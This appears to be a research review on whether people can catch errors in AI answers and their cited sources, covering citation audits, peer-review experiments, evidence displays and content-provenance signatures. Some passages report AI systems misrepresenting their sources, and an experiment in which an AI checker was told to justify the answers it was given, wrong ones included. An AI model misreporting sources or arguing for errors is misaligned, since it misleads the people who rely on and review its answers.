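The results are in the same range as Agnoli and colleagues' estimate for Google's AI Overviews. Seo and colleagues mention a 2023 audit that found full support for 51.5% of statements. The questions and scoring differ too much for these numbers to show whether AI systems have improved.

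Seo and colleagues also scored whether each source was suitable for the subject. A personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources. Models that represented their sources faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku had rates of 30.1% and 12.3%. Unsuitable sources aren't necessarily wrong, but if they contain more errors, the models that do best on citation checks may pass on more errors from their sources than you would expect from their scores.

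### What a perfect check would miss

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 contain introduced errors, ten contain inherited errors, and the rest are correct. A reviewer who opens every citation and never misses a mismatch catches all 60 introduced errors but none of the ten inherited ones. If the same reviewer opens only one citation in four, 45 introduced errors also get through. Persuading reviewers to open more citations can therefore reduce the number of undetected errors from 70 to ten at best.

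The limit matters more as AI systems get better at representing their sources. The perfect reviewer above catches 60 of 70 wrong answers, or 86%. If a better model introduces only five errors and the documents stay the same, the reviewer catches five of 15, or 33%. The answers are more reliable and the reviewer is just as careful, but a citation check can't find most of the remaining errors.

Answers with several citations can partly avoid this problem. If two cited pages cover the same claim and only one is corrupted, a reviewer who opens both will see that they disagree, so checking the citations also tests the sources. This works only if the pages are independent, so it won't help if one was copied from the other. It also won't help if each citation supports a different sentence, because the nurse would then find the dose on only one page.

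### Clues on an opened page

A reviewer who opens a corrupted page may still find a reason to doubt it, such as an odd domain, an old date or contradictory statements, so it is worth opening sources even when the answer probably matches them. The citation experiments contain some indirect evidence on the larger question of how well people can judge whether a page is true.

The best evidence concerns contradictions. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI system, Theta, answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't chosen which answers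 would contradict themselves, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier.

Those contradictions were in the answer, where everyone could see them. A contradiction on a cited page can help only people who open the page and read beyond the sentence they were looking for.

There is less evidence about how people respond to the domains of cited sources. In the interviews by Kim and colleagues, some people became less confident when links were broken or the sources weren't reputable. But in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who hovered over a random citation could see an address unrelated to their question, and they trusted the chatbot's next answers as much as before. Harder work may also make people less alert to such clues. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate AI answers in three rounds and found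 that they relied more on fluency and other surface features as the tasks became denser.

Citation clues can also cause false alarms. Seo and colleagues describe a model that cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at a web address that had stopped working months earlier. A reader who took the dead link as a warning sign would have distrusted an excellent source. On a question about fish oil and vitamin A, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. The blogs were a poor basis for medical advice, but a reader who rejected every answer citing one would have rejected the same conclusion that appeared alongside the better source.

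The available clues depend on how the source became corrupted. A date can expose an outdated guideline if the page shows one and the reader knows that the advice has changed. An unfamiliar domain can expose a website set up to spread a falsehood, but not a false comment on a well-known forum. The nurse's altered guideline might offer neither clue, because it is on the hospital's own website and may carry a recent date.

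## Can people tell that a source itself is wrong?

People are fairly good at telling true news from false when researchers ask them to. But reviewers for a leading medical journal found only about three in ten of the serious errors that researchers had planted in test papers. An altered guideline is probably harder to catch, because a single wrong digit on an otherwise trustworthy page gives readers almost no sign that anything is wrong. They have to check other sources, and in one series of experiments, people who did so became more likely to believe false stories.

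### True and false news

Psychologists call the ability to tell true claims from false ones "truth discernment". In a typical experiment, people read a mix of true news stories and false ones that fact-checkers have debunked, and rate how accurate each seems. The higher they rate the true stories relative to the false ones, the better their discernment.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 articles on such experiments, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news, a large gap by the standards of psychology. According to Reporterzy.info's *How do we assess news credibility*, 298 of the 303 results were in that direction, and 79.9% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news overall.

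Participants were also better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. People judging AI answers have mostly been too trusting instead, as HAT-Lab's participants were when they noticed nothing unusual in most of the corrupted tasks. This may be because people rating news stories know that some are false and lose nothing by doubting a true one, whereas a nurse who doubts a correct dose delays a patient's treatment.

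Participants were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics (by 0.78 standard deviations), but Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that this scepticism affected how well they told true stories from false ones. A reviewer who distrusts drug companies might likewise reject more of the doses listed on a company's website, whether or not the doses are correct.

The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis of 31 US studies in which older adults, Democrats and people with stronger analytical thinking skills were better at telling true news from false. Analytical thinking helps when a story doesn't make sense, but a nurse can't work out by reasoning that a plausible starting dose of 45 mg should be 15 mg.

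Fact-checkers had picked out the false stories in these experiments, and most such stories are false as a whole. A reader can doubt the claim that Ukraine bombed its own monastery without knowing anything about the monastery, because the claim is surprising and serves an obvious interest. The 1.12 figure measures how well people detect falsehoods like that, so it is weak evidence of how well they would detect one wrong number on an otherwise true page.

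### Leaving the page

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar website and opening new tabs to find out what others say about the site and its claims. Whoever runs the site controls its design, list of staff and references, which are the natural things to check when judging it.

For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information on social and political issues. The historians and students were often fooled by features a site's owner can easily manipulate, such as an official look. The fact-checkers left the site to investigate it.

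The fact-checkers were also more careful about what they clicked. Digital Promise, an education organisation, reports that they took longer than the others to sort through search results and were the most selective and most accurate in judging sources. Wineburg and McGrew call this habit "click restraint". One fact-checker explained, "I always want to make sure."

The historians' results are more surprising, since historians evaluate documents for a living. Their skill apparently didn't carry over to websites, just as technical skill didn't help the IT professionals in HAT-Lab. But with only ten people in each professional group and no random assignment, Wineburg and McGrew couldn't show that lateral reading itself made the fact-checkers more accurate. Fact-checkers also know more about which organisations are reliable, which could explain their accuracy.

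Lateral reading works best when the publisher is unreliable. A voter who looked up *The Alaska Independent* might have learned that a partisan group runs it. A nurse who looked up the hospital that published her guideline would learn that it is real and has a good reputation, which would give her one more reason to believe the altered dose. To catch the error, she has to look up the dose itself.

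### When searching makes things worse

Looking up the claim is common advice too. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reports that media literacy advocates tell people to open new tabs and look for confirmation or debunking instead of scrolling further down the page. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*.

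Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* describes an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of recently published news stories, some after being encouraged to search online. Among 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would have after a search. The researchers repeated the experiment four times with consistent results.

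The increase was concentrated among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information, which suggests that the poor results caused it. Nieman Lab raises another possibility, that people find an idea more convincing when they have worked to discover it. If effort alone were responsible, though, belief should also have risen among people who got good results. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't decide who got poor results. People who got them may have typed different searches or been more willing to believe the story to begin with.

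Aslett and colleagues found that searching also consistently increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, which is an improvement, but they found inconsistent evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources. Together, these results look more like a greater willingness to believe unfamiliar publishers than a change in how well people told true stories from false ones.

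The experiment suggests that searching may not expose an inherited error, because a reviewer who searches for a false claim may well find other pages that make it. If the story is only a few hours old, there may be nothing else to find. The nurse has one advantage, which is that pharmacists and drug regulators recorded the correct dose long before anyone altered the guideline, so she will find it if she opens a standard drug reference. If she types "45 mg starting dose" into a search engine, she may get pages that contain those words, including copies of the altered guideline. Her choice of where to look probably matters more than whether she checks at all, which is consistent with the care the fact-checkers took with search results.

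### Errors planted in manuscripts

Peer reviewers, researchers who assess papers before journals publish them, are a closer match for professionals who check AI answers. They know the field, and their job includes finding faults. The paper they review may itself be wrong, and they usually have no correct version to compare it with.

In an experiment published in 1998, staff at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, and 221 responded. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the errors. None found more than five, and 16% found none. Reviewers who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment did about as well as the others.

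One of those who didn't know later wrote to Times Higher Education to object to how the journal's former editor had described the results. The reviewer had told the *BMJ* that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listed three of the flaws, and offered to take a closer look if the editors wanted one. The experiment's scoring counted this as missing most of the errors, although the review gave the editors sound advice. Counting errors can therefore make reviewers look worse than they are when a document has many serious faults, any one of which would justify rejection.

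The *BMJ* later ran a larger trial, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers reporting randomised trials. On average, the 607 reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning the trial hadn't assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were especially unreliable at detecting errors about the context of the study.

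These averages may be too high for the later papers. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report of the same trial, shows that reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 against 2.67). On the other hand, some reviewers may have made less effort than usual, because the journal didn't pay them and had told them that the papers were part of a study.

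Training helped a little. After reviewers had assessed the first paper, the researchers sent some to a one-day workshop on appraising trials, gave others a package to study at home, and gave the rest no training. The table shows how many of the nine major errors each group then found.

| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
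| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers who had studied at home found about one more error than untrained reviewers. The difference was smaller on the third paper and no longer statistically significant, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved. Yet when asked after the workshop, 81% of the participants who answered expected their reviews to improve.

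Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper (92% with home study and 84% with the workshop, against 76% without training). Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so these recommendations were correct. But the trial included no intact papers, so Schroter and colleagues couldn't tell whether training also made reviewers reject more good ones.

Later research has found much the same. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training "may slightly improve" reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to consult a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods.

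Peer reviewers also seem to miss serious faults in real papers. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes an analysis of 260 peer reviews of papers that journals later retracted. Of these reviews, 73.8% missed the problem that led to the retraction, and only 8.1% recommended rejection. This probably exaggerates how much reviewers miss, because the analysis covers only papers that were published. If reviewers spot a fatal problem and the journal rejects the paper, it may never be published, so it can't be retracted.

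### Contradictions in plain sight

Reviewers might do better if told exactly what to look for. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 people a published study of a stem-cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures, defined as two or more statements that couldn't all be true. The paper already contained 39 discrepancies, so the researchers didn't plant any.

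Readers could find many of these errors with arithmetic alone. One group had 200 patients, so each made up 0.5% of it, and the reported figure of 18.1% was impossible. Elsewhere, patients' average oxygen use fell by 7 millilitres a minute, from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3. Some patients were also reported to have attended check-ups after they had died.

The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the most noticeable discrepancy, a large difference between the two groups of patients at the start of the study, was missed by 82% of readers. Among readers who reported how long they spent on the paper, the median was 20 minutes.

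Half of the readers were medical students, but the other half also found a median of zero discrepancies. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. Individual results varied widely, and one person found 26.

Many readers apparently didn't follow the instruction to look for errors. When asked afterwards how they had read the paper, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Others had compared the two groups of patients or thought about the conclusions, which is how people normally read a trial. Such an instruction may not be enough to change that habit. Automated checks don't depend on how people read, and *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, a study of psychology journals, links one such check of reported statistics to far fewer inconsistencies.

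Cole and colleagues chose a paper with an extraordinary number of problems, and the readers were volunteers with no stake in it, so 95.3% isn't an estimate of what a careful professional would miss at work. But unlike the nurse, these readers had been told to expect errors and had everything they needed on the page.

### Papers that misquote other papers

Journal articles are among the best sources an AI system can cite, but they pass on errors too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical publications with the works cited for them. Across about 32,000 quotations and paraphrases, 16.9% were wrong in some way.

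About half of those errors (8.0% of all quotations) were serious, usually because the cited work didn't support the claim at all. For example, authors wrote that short-term memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. Minor errors included writing "42 patients" when the original described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate varies so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. It hasn't improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s, and prestigious journals do only slightly better than others.

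If an AI assistant repeats the claim about Korsakoff's syndrome and cites the paper it came from, the answer will pass a citation check. To find the problem, a reviewer would also have to look up the source that the paper cites for the claim.

Some claims go through several papers before they reach the reader. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations were "secondary", meaning that the author cited, for example, a review article for a finding the review had taken from another source. If each step had an independent 8% chance of introducing a serious error, a claim that had gone through three steps would have about a 22% chance of being seriously wrong (1 − 0.92³). The real figure could be lower, because a later author may go back to the original and correct the mistake.

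These errors are usually easy to find once somebody looks. Baethge and Jergas, who are also journal editors, say checking a quotation is often straightforward, and the people who did the checking mostly agreed with one another. So the errors probably survive because hardly anyone opens the references. In the stem-cell paper, people had the tables in front of them and still didn't notice the contradictions. A reviewer of AI answers can likewise miss an error by not opening the source, or by reading it and not noticing the problem.

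Baethge and Jergas think that AI systems may spread existing quotation errors because the systems learn from the published record, but that AI could also help find these errors.

### Why one altered detail is harder

Readers are much more likely to become suspicious of a document with several errors than of one with a single error, such as an altered guideline. In the *BMJ*'s 1998 experiment, reviewers found a quarter of the eight planted errors on average, but 84% of reviewers found at least one. If the paper had contained only one of those errors, chosen at random, about a quarter of the reviewers would have found it.

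Most planted errors also leave traces inside the document. A reviewer who knows how trials work can recognise biased randomisation from the description of the method, and any reader can calculate that 18.1% of 200 patients is not a whole number. The altered guideline has no such trace, and its publisher and tone don't suggest an error either.

Newer experiments suggest that the severity of an error affects whether reviewers catch it, although they tested AI reviewers instead of people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant. The AI reviewers generally caught more of the severe errors. For instance, a reversed conclusion was easier to find than a small change to a cited number.

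Errors were much harder to catch when detecting them required another document. On the astrophysics papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence prompt, found 80.0% of the planted numerical errors, which it could detect by comparing figures within the same paper. It found only 22.2% of the errors in how the papers described other people's work. A system the researchers built to fetch and read the cited papers found 46.7% of those. The researchers didn't match the two kinds of error for difficulty, so some of the gap may come from the examples they chose.

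The system that fetched the cited papers lost its advantage on the machine-learning papers, where it found 53% of the citation errors and the best general-purpose models found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models already knew the machine-learning literature better.

Missing information may be the hardest error to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so obvious that AI systems found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it. The best system then found 71 errors. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged the omission.

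People may respond differently to gaps than AI systems do, and Litvak had no human reviewers for comparison. But a deletion would be difficult for anyone to detect. If someone removed a warning about kidney disease from the nurse's guideline, the page would contain no false sentence for her to doubt, so she would have to know already that the warning belonged there.

### When the second source copied the first

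If the page gives no sign of the error, the nurse needs a second, independent source. In the earlier example, she opened the altered page, saw 45 mg, and reasonably lowered her estimate of the chance that the answer was wrong from 70% to 19%. Suppose she now finds a second page that also gives 45 mg. An independent author would arrive at the same wrong dose by chance perhaps 2% of the time, but a page copied from the altered one would always give it.

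If q is the chance that the second page is a copy, the chance of seeing agreement when the dose is wrong is a = q + (1 − q) × 0.02. Assuming she would always see agreement if the dose were right, she should now put the chance that it is wrong at 0.19a / (0.19a + 0.81).

| Chance that the second page is a copy | Chance that 45 mg is wrong, after both pages agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 11% |
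| 90% | 17% |
| 100% | 19% |

An independent page would almost settle the matter, but copies give her no new evidence, no matter how many she finds or how thorough the search feels. She usually can't determine q, because pages seldom cite the source of a number and two websites with different names and designs may have the same origin. A second chatbot may also have retrieved the same guideline.

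The stem-cell paper described an observational study of 391 patients, in which the researchers followed people who did or didn't have the treatment. Another publication had numerically identical data but described a blinded randomised trial of 578 patients, which would normally be much stronger evidence. A doctor who doubted the observational study and looked for confirmation would have found what looked like a larger and better trial with the same result.

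In that case, the matching figures should have made readers more suspicious, because two separate groups of patients would never produce the same figures throughout. But only someone who compared the tables would notice the match. When Cole and colleagues showed the journal's editors the evidence, the editors didn't consider the problem serious and published a note about partial duplication. With a drug dose, a match wouldn't be suspicious at all, because independent references ought to give the same number.

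Some of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers searched and found that the test papers came from articles already in print. Some of them realised that someone had deliberately corrupted the papers and looked harder for errors. Others assumed that the papers must be good because a journal had already published them, when they should have compared the test papers with the intact originals.

Copies can also persuade through repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined 182 studies of people's tendency to rate a statement as more truthful when they have seen it before. By the time the nurse has read the AI's answer, the cited page and two copies of it, she has seen "45 mg" four times. The number may have begun to look right to her, even if she suspects that the pages share an origin.

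Disagreement between sources is often more informative than agreement. If the nurse finds a page that gives 15 mg, either at least one page is wrong or out of date, or the pages concern different patients. The latter causes false alarms, because the correct dose can depend on a patient's age or illness. She would need to read both pages closely, or ask a pharmacist, before deciding which to believe.

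An old copy of the same page can provide that disagreement, even though it isn't independent. If someone changed 15 mg to 45 mg last week, a version saved last year still shows 15 mg. But if a pharmacist mistyped the dose when the page was new, every saved version contains the mistake. And if 45 mg was correct until the hospital lowered the dose last spring, an old copy will match the outdated page and make the wrong dose look well established.

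## Which displays of evidence and provenance help reviewers?

Reviewers catch most of the AI's misreadings when they can see the relevant passages beside the answer. When they see an AI's explanation instead, they may miss more than half. But passages from a corrupted page will agree with an answer copied from it, so reviewers need to see an independent source to catch those errors. An experiment with 560 people suggests that showing an independent source helps, although none of the errors it tested came from a corrupted source.

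The table shows which causes of the nurse's wrong dose each display could reveal, if she looked at it and understood it.

| Display | The assistant misread the page | An outsider altered the page | A pharmacist mistyped the dose | The dose has since changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the cited page | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reliability rating of the publisher | No | No | No | No |
| Publication date | No | No | No | Perhaps |
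| Edit history | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Digital signature | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Current independent reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Full article, passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of showing people the evidence for an AI's answers. They recruited 162 US adults and used three magazine-style articles about protecting endangered animals. For each article, an AI had filled in five details, such as where the study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of these details with plausible wrong answers, such as Alberta as the location of a Scottish study, so that on average 30% of the answers each person judged were wrong.

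A third of the participants got the full article as a searchable PDF, another third got only the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the rest got only an AI-written explanation. The researchers dropped articles where people had hardly opened this material, so the results measure how well people notice errors when they look at it, but not how often they look.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
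|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (derived) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| False-alarm rate (derived) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and m the share of wrong ones. Then:

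acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6m − 0.3, so m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60. For the AI explanation, m = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) / 0.60 ≈ 0.60, so people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers and caught about 40%.

These estimates fit the tests that Irons and colleagues ran on the wrong answers alone. People with the AI explanation scored 1.18 standard deviations below those with the full article and 1.78 below those with the passages. The estimated gaps of 33 and 40 points imply standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points, which are plausible when each person judges only four or five wrong answers. The seven-point difference between the passages and the full article could be due to chance.

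Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, because people with the AI explanation hardly ever rejected a right answer. By the derived rates, all three groups were about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones (d′ of 1.8 to 2.0), but the explanation made people much less willing to flag anything. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 95% with the AI explanation, 90% with the full article, and 84% with the passages. An employer who chose a display by speed and accuracy would pick the AI explanation, even though people missed the most errors with it.

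The experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage, though. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. The 40% was therefore measured with a supposed checker that usually argued for the error, and an AI that really checked might help much more.

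People who read the explanations also put more trust in the AI that had written the answers (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 for people with the full article and 4.3 for those with the passages). They didn't trust the explanations any more than other people trusted the article. The display made no significant difference to accuracy for short facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation.

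All three articles were correct, so the errors were only in the answers. The passages would work differently for the nurse because her guideline itself was altered. The software chose paragraphs that matched the words of the answer, so for the answer "45 mg", it would probably show her the altered row. It would also leave out the rest of the page, where she might have noticed an old date or a dose that didn't fit.

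### Evidence in the same window

People look at evidence far more when they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any. People have clicked on links to outside websites far less, even in experiments.

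For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. If choosing more research counts as flagging a verdict, the catch rate was 64.3% and the false-alarm rate was 26.6%, for a d′ of about 1.0. This way of counting is generous, because a person can choose more research without having noticed an error.

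Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI's output well. However, everyone in the experiment had the documents, so the results can't show how many more of the AI's wrong verdicts people would have used without them. The researchers varied the explanation instead. Some people read why the AI had reached its verdict, some read why it was more or less certain, and some got only the verdict and a percentage. These differences had no significant effect on how often people used wrong verdicts, but they did affect how much people read. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

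The researchers hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants looked for other signs of quality, and some relied on statistics. One would usually side with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed who the sources were. This is worrying because inherited errors may themselves be numbers, and an incorrect "45 mg" in a neat table looks like hard evidence.

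*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) used a display that showed where an answer came from. Participants saw pairs of RAG answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents, and the other drew on partly relevant ones or on the model's memory. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading notes about both. Depending on the question, the notes listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or named topics the answer had left out. An answer from memory came with a note that it had "no traceable origin".

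People preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. That is a large improvement, but the notes made it almost obvious which answer was better, and people still didn't choose it in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave practical examples. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the judgments. Answering the same question twice may also have led people to think they were supposed to change their minds.

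"Better" here meant better supported. An answer copied from the altered guideline would get the favourable note, with a link to the wrong dose, which would increase trust in the answer.

### Labels, icons and buttons

A smaller display takes less effort to read but gives reviewers less to check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the answer came with source icons, a confidence label or percentage, sources together with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing.

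On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated wrong answers 3.63 on average and right answers 3.78. The type of indicator explained about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings, and no two types differed significantly. Both right and wrong answers got slightly higher ratings with source icons alone than with some of the other indicators.

The indicators were unlikely to help, because people saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, and the researchers showed high and low confidence equally with right and wrong answers. People still rated answers marked as high confidence higher (3.77) than those marked as low confidence (3.62), a difference about as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

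Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people become more sceptical if they have a way to check. Their 477 participants each asked a health chatbot a question and got a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The chatbot was either more or less conversational. It also offered one of four verification options:

- no way to check,
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong,
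- a button that people could click to check the answer,
- a button that they had to click before continuing.

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the people who could check the answer did so. The icon's weak result is similar to HAT-Lab's, where few people noticed anything after a single notice at the start.

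People who chose to click may have had doubts already, so their lower trust may not all be due to the button. The compulsory button reduces this problem because even trusting people had to click it. Every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always the right response, and Liao and Sundar couldn't measure how often the button would make people doubt a correct answer.

For errors inherited from a source, what the button checks matters more than whether people click it. This button let people see whether evidence supported the answer. If a hospital's version compared the answer only with the cited page, it would confirm the nurse's 45 mg. Making the click compulsory would then show that confirmation to every nurse.

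### Ratings for publishers

NewsGuard (2026) now sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that puts a score out of 100 beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The announcement includes no test of whether the scores help users reject false answers.

There is good evidence on an earlier version, which put coloured shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) randomly offered some people an incentive to install it and surveyed 3,337 people about three weeks later. The shields had no detectable effect on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of even 0.07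 standard deviations. The shields also didn't improve the average quality of the news read by a subgroup of 968 people whose browsing the researchers could follow.

One reason may be that most people had little unreliable news to avoid. More than 65% of the 968 participants hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the trial. Among the tenth with the worst reading habits, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the shields were on, but Aslett and colleagues found this only in an unplanned analysis. Ratings might have more effect in chatbots, which cited partisan sites in nearly half of the answers in NewsGuard's election audit. The trial also measured what people believed weeks later, and they may have heard the false claims on television or from friends, where there were no shields.

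Other trials of source information have had mixed results. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports a benefit in a simulated social media feed. *Virtual lab coats* tested badges that verified an author's identity or professional credentials in two experiments, with 525 and 590 people, and found no clear effect on credibility until the researchers had explained the badges. Publisher names and logos have also helped little, and Aslett and colleagues suggest that people know too little about obscure publishers to learn anything from a name.

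Labels can change how people judge unlabelled items. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims the images illustrated. But people also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. They treated information about who or what had made an image as evidence of whether the claim was true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports the same confusion with text, where the label lowered belief even in true headlines.

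Like looking up the publisher, a rating for a whole site can't reveal one altered page on a trustworthy site. If the nurse had become used to red marks on bad sources, a green mark beside the altered dose might be worse than no mark.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can reveal some altered pages that a publisher rating can't. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to an image, video, recording or document. It calls these histories Content Credentials. They work like this:

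1. The software that creates or edits a file records statements about it, such as the date, the tools and any use of AI.
2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anything in the file changes.
3. The software signs the statements and the hash with a private key, which only the signer should have.
4. The reader's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It uses a matching public key to check the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

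If everything matches, the reader knows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that the key holder vouched for the statements. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust decisions on the signer's identity. The software processes a dose only as characters in a file, so it can sign either 15 or 45 without checking which is correct.

Suppose the hospital signs its guideline with the correct dose and an outsider then changes 15 to 45. The hash no longer matches, so the check fails, and the nurse has a reason to doubt a page that looks correct. But the check passes if a pharmacist types 45 before the hospital signs the page, or if an insider changes the dose and signs the new version with the hospital's key. An outdated page also passes, though the signed date might make a careful reader look for a newer one.

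An attacker can also delete the credential. No check then fails, because the file has no record to check, and most files have never had one. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. The standard allows for invisible watermarks that help software find a deleted record, but these don't help with a page that nobody signed.

C2PA states that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential can show how someone produced a photograph but not whether the event in it happened.

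Signatures are harder to use with RAG because a signature covers the whole file, while the model reads short chunks of it. A chunk can't be verified on its own, so the software would have to verify each file before splitting it and store the result with every chunk. If it checked the file only on arrival, it could miss a later change to its stored copy.

### What people make of an edit history

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) tested a display based on the C2PA standard with 595 people in the US and UK. Participants rated claims about images and videos in an imitation of Twitter, then rated them again with a panel they could open to see where each image or video came from and how it had been edited.

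The panels worked best on deceptive images made by combining parts of other images. Agreement with the false claims about these images fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale. The history was useful here because the editing was what made the images deceptive.

The panels also caused false alarms, because people treated a fault in the record as a fault in the content. Feng and colleagues had marked some of the records as incomplete or invalid, as many would be in practice. Agreement with true claims fell by 0.45 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.24 when it was invalid. Nobody rated the feed twice without panels, so seeing it a second time could explain some of these changes. But when different groups of people saw the same true news item, its rating fell by 0.43 points more with an incomplete record than with a normal one.

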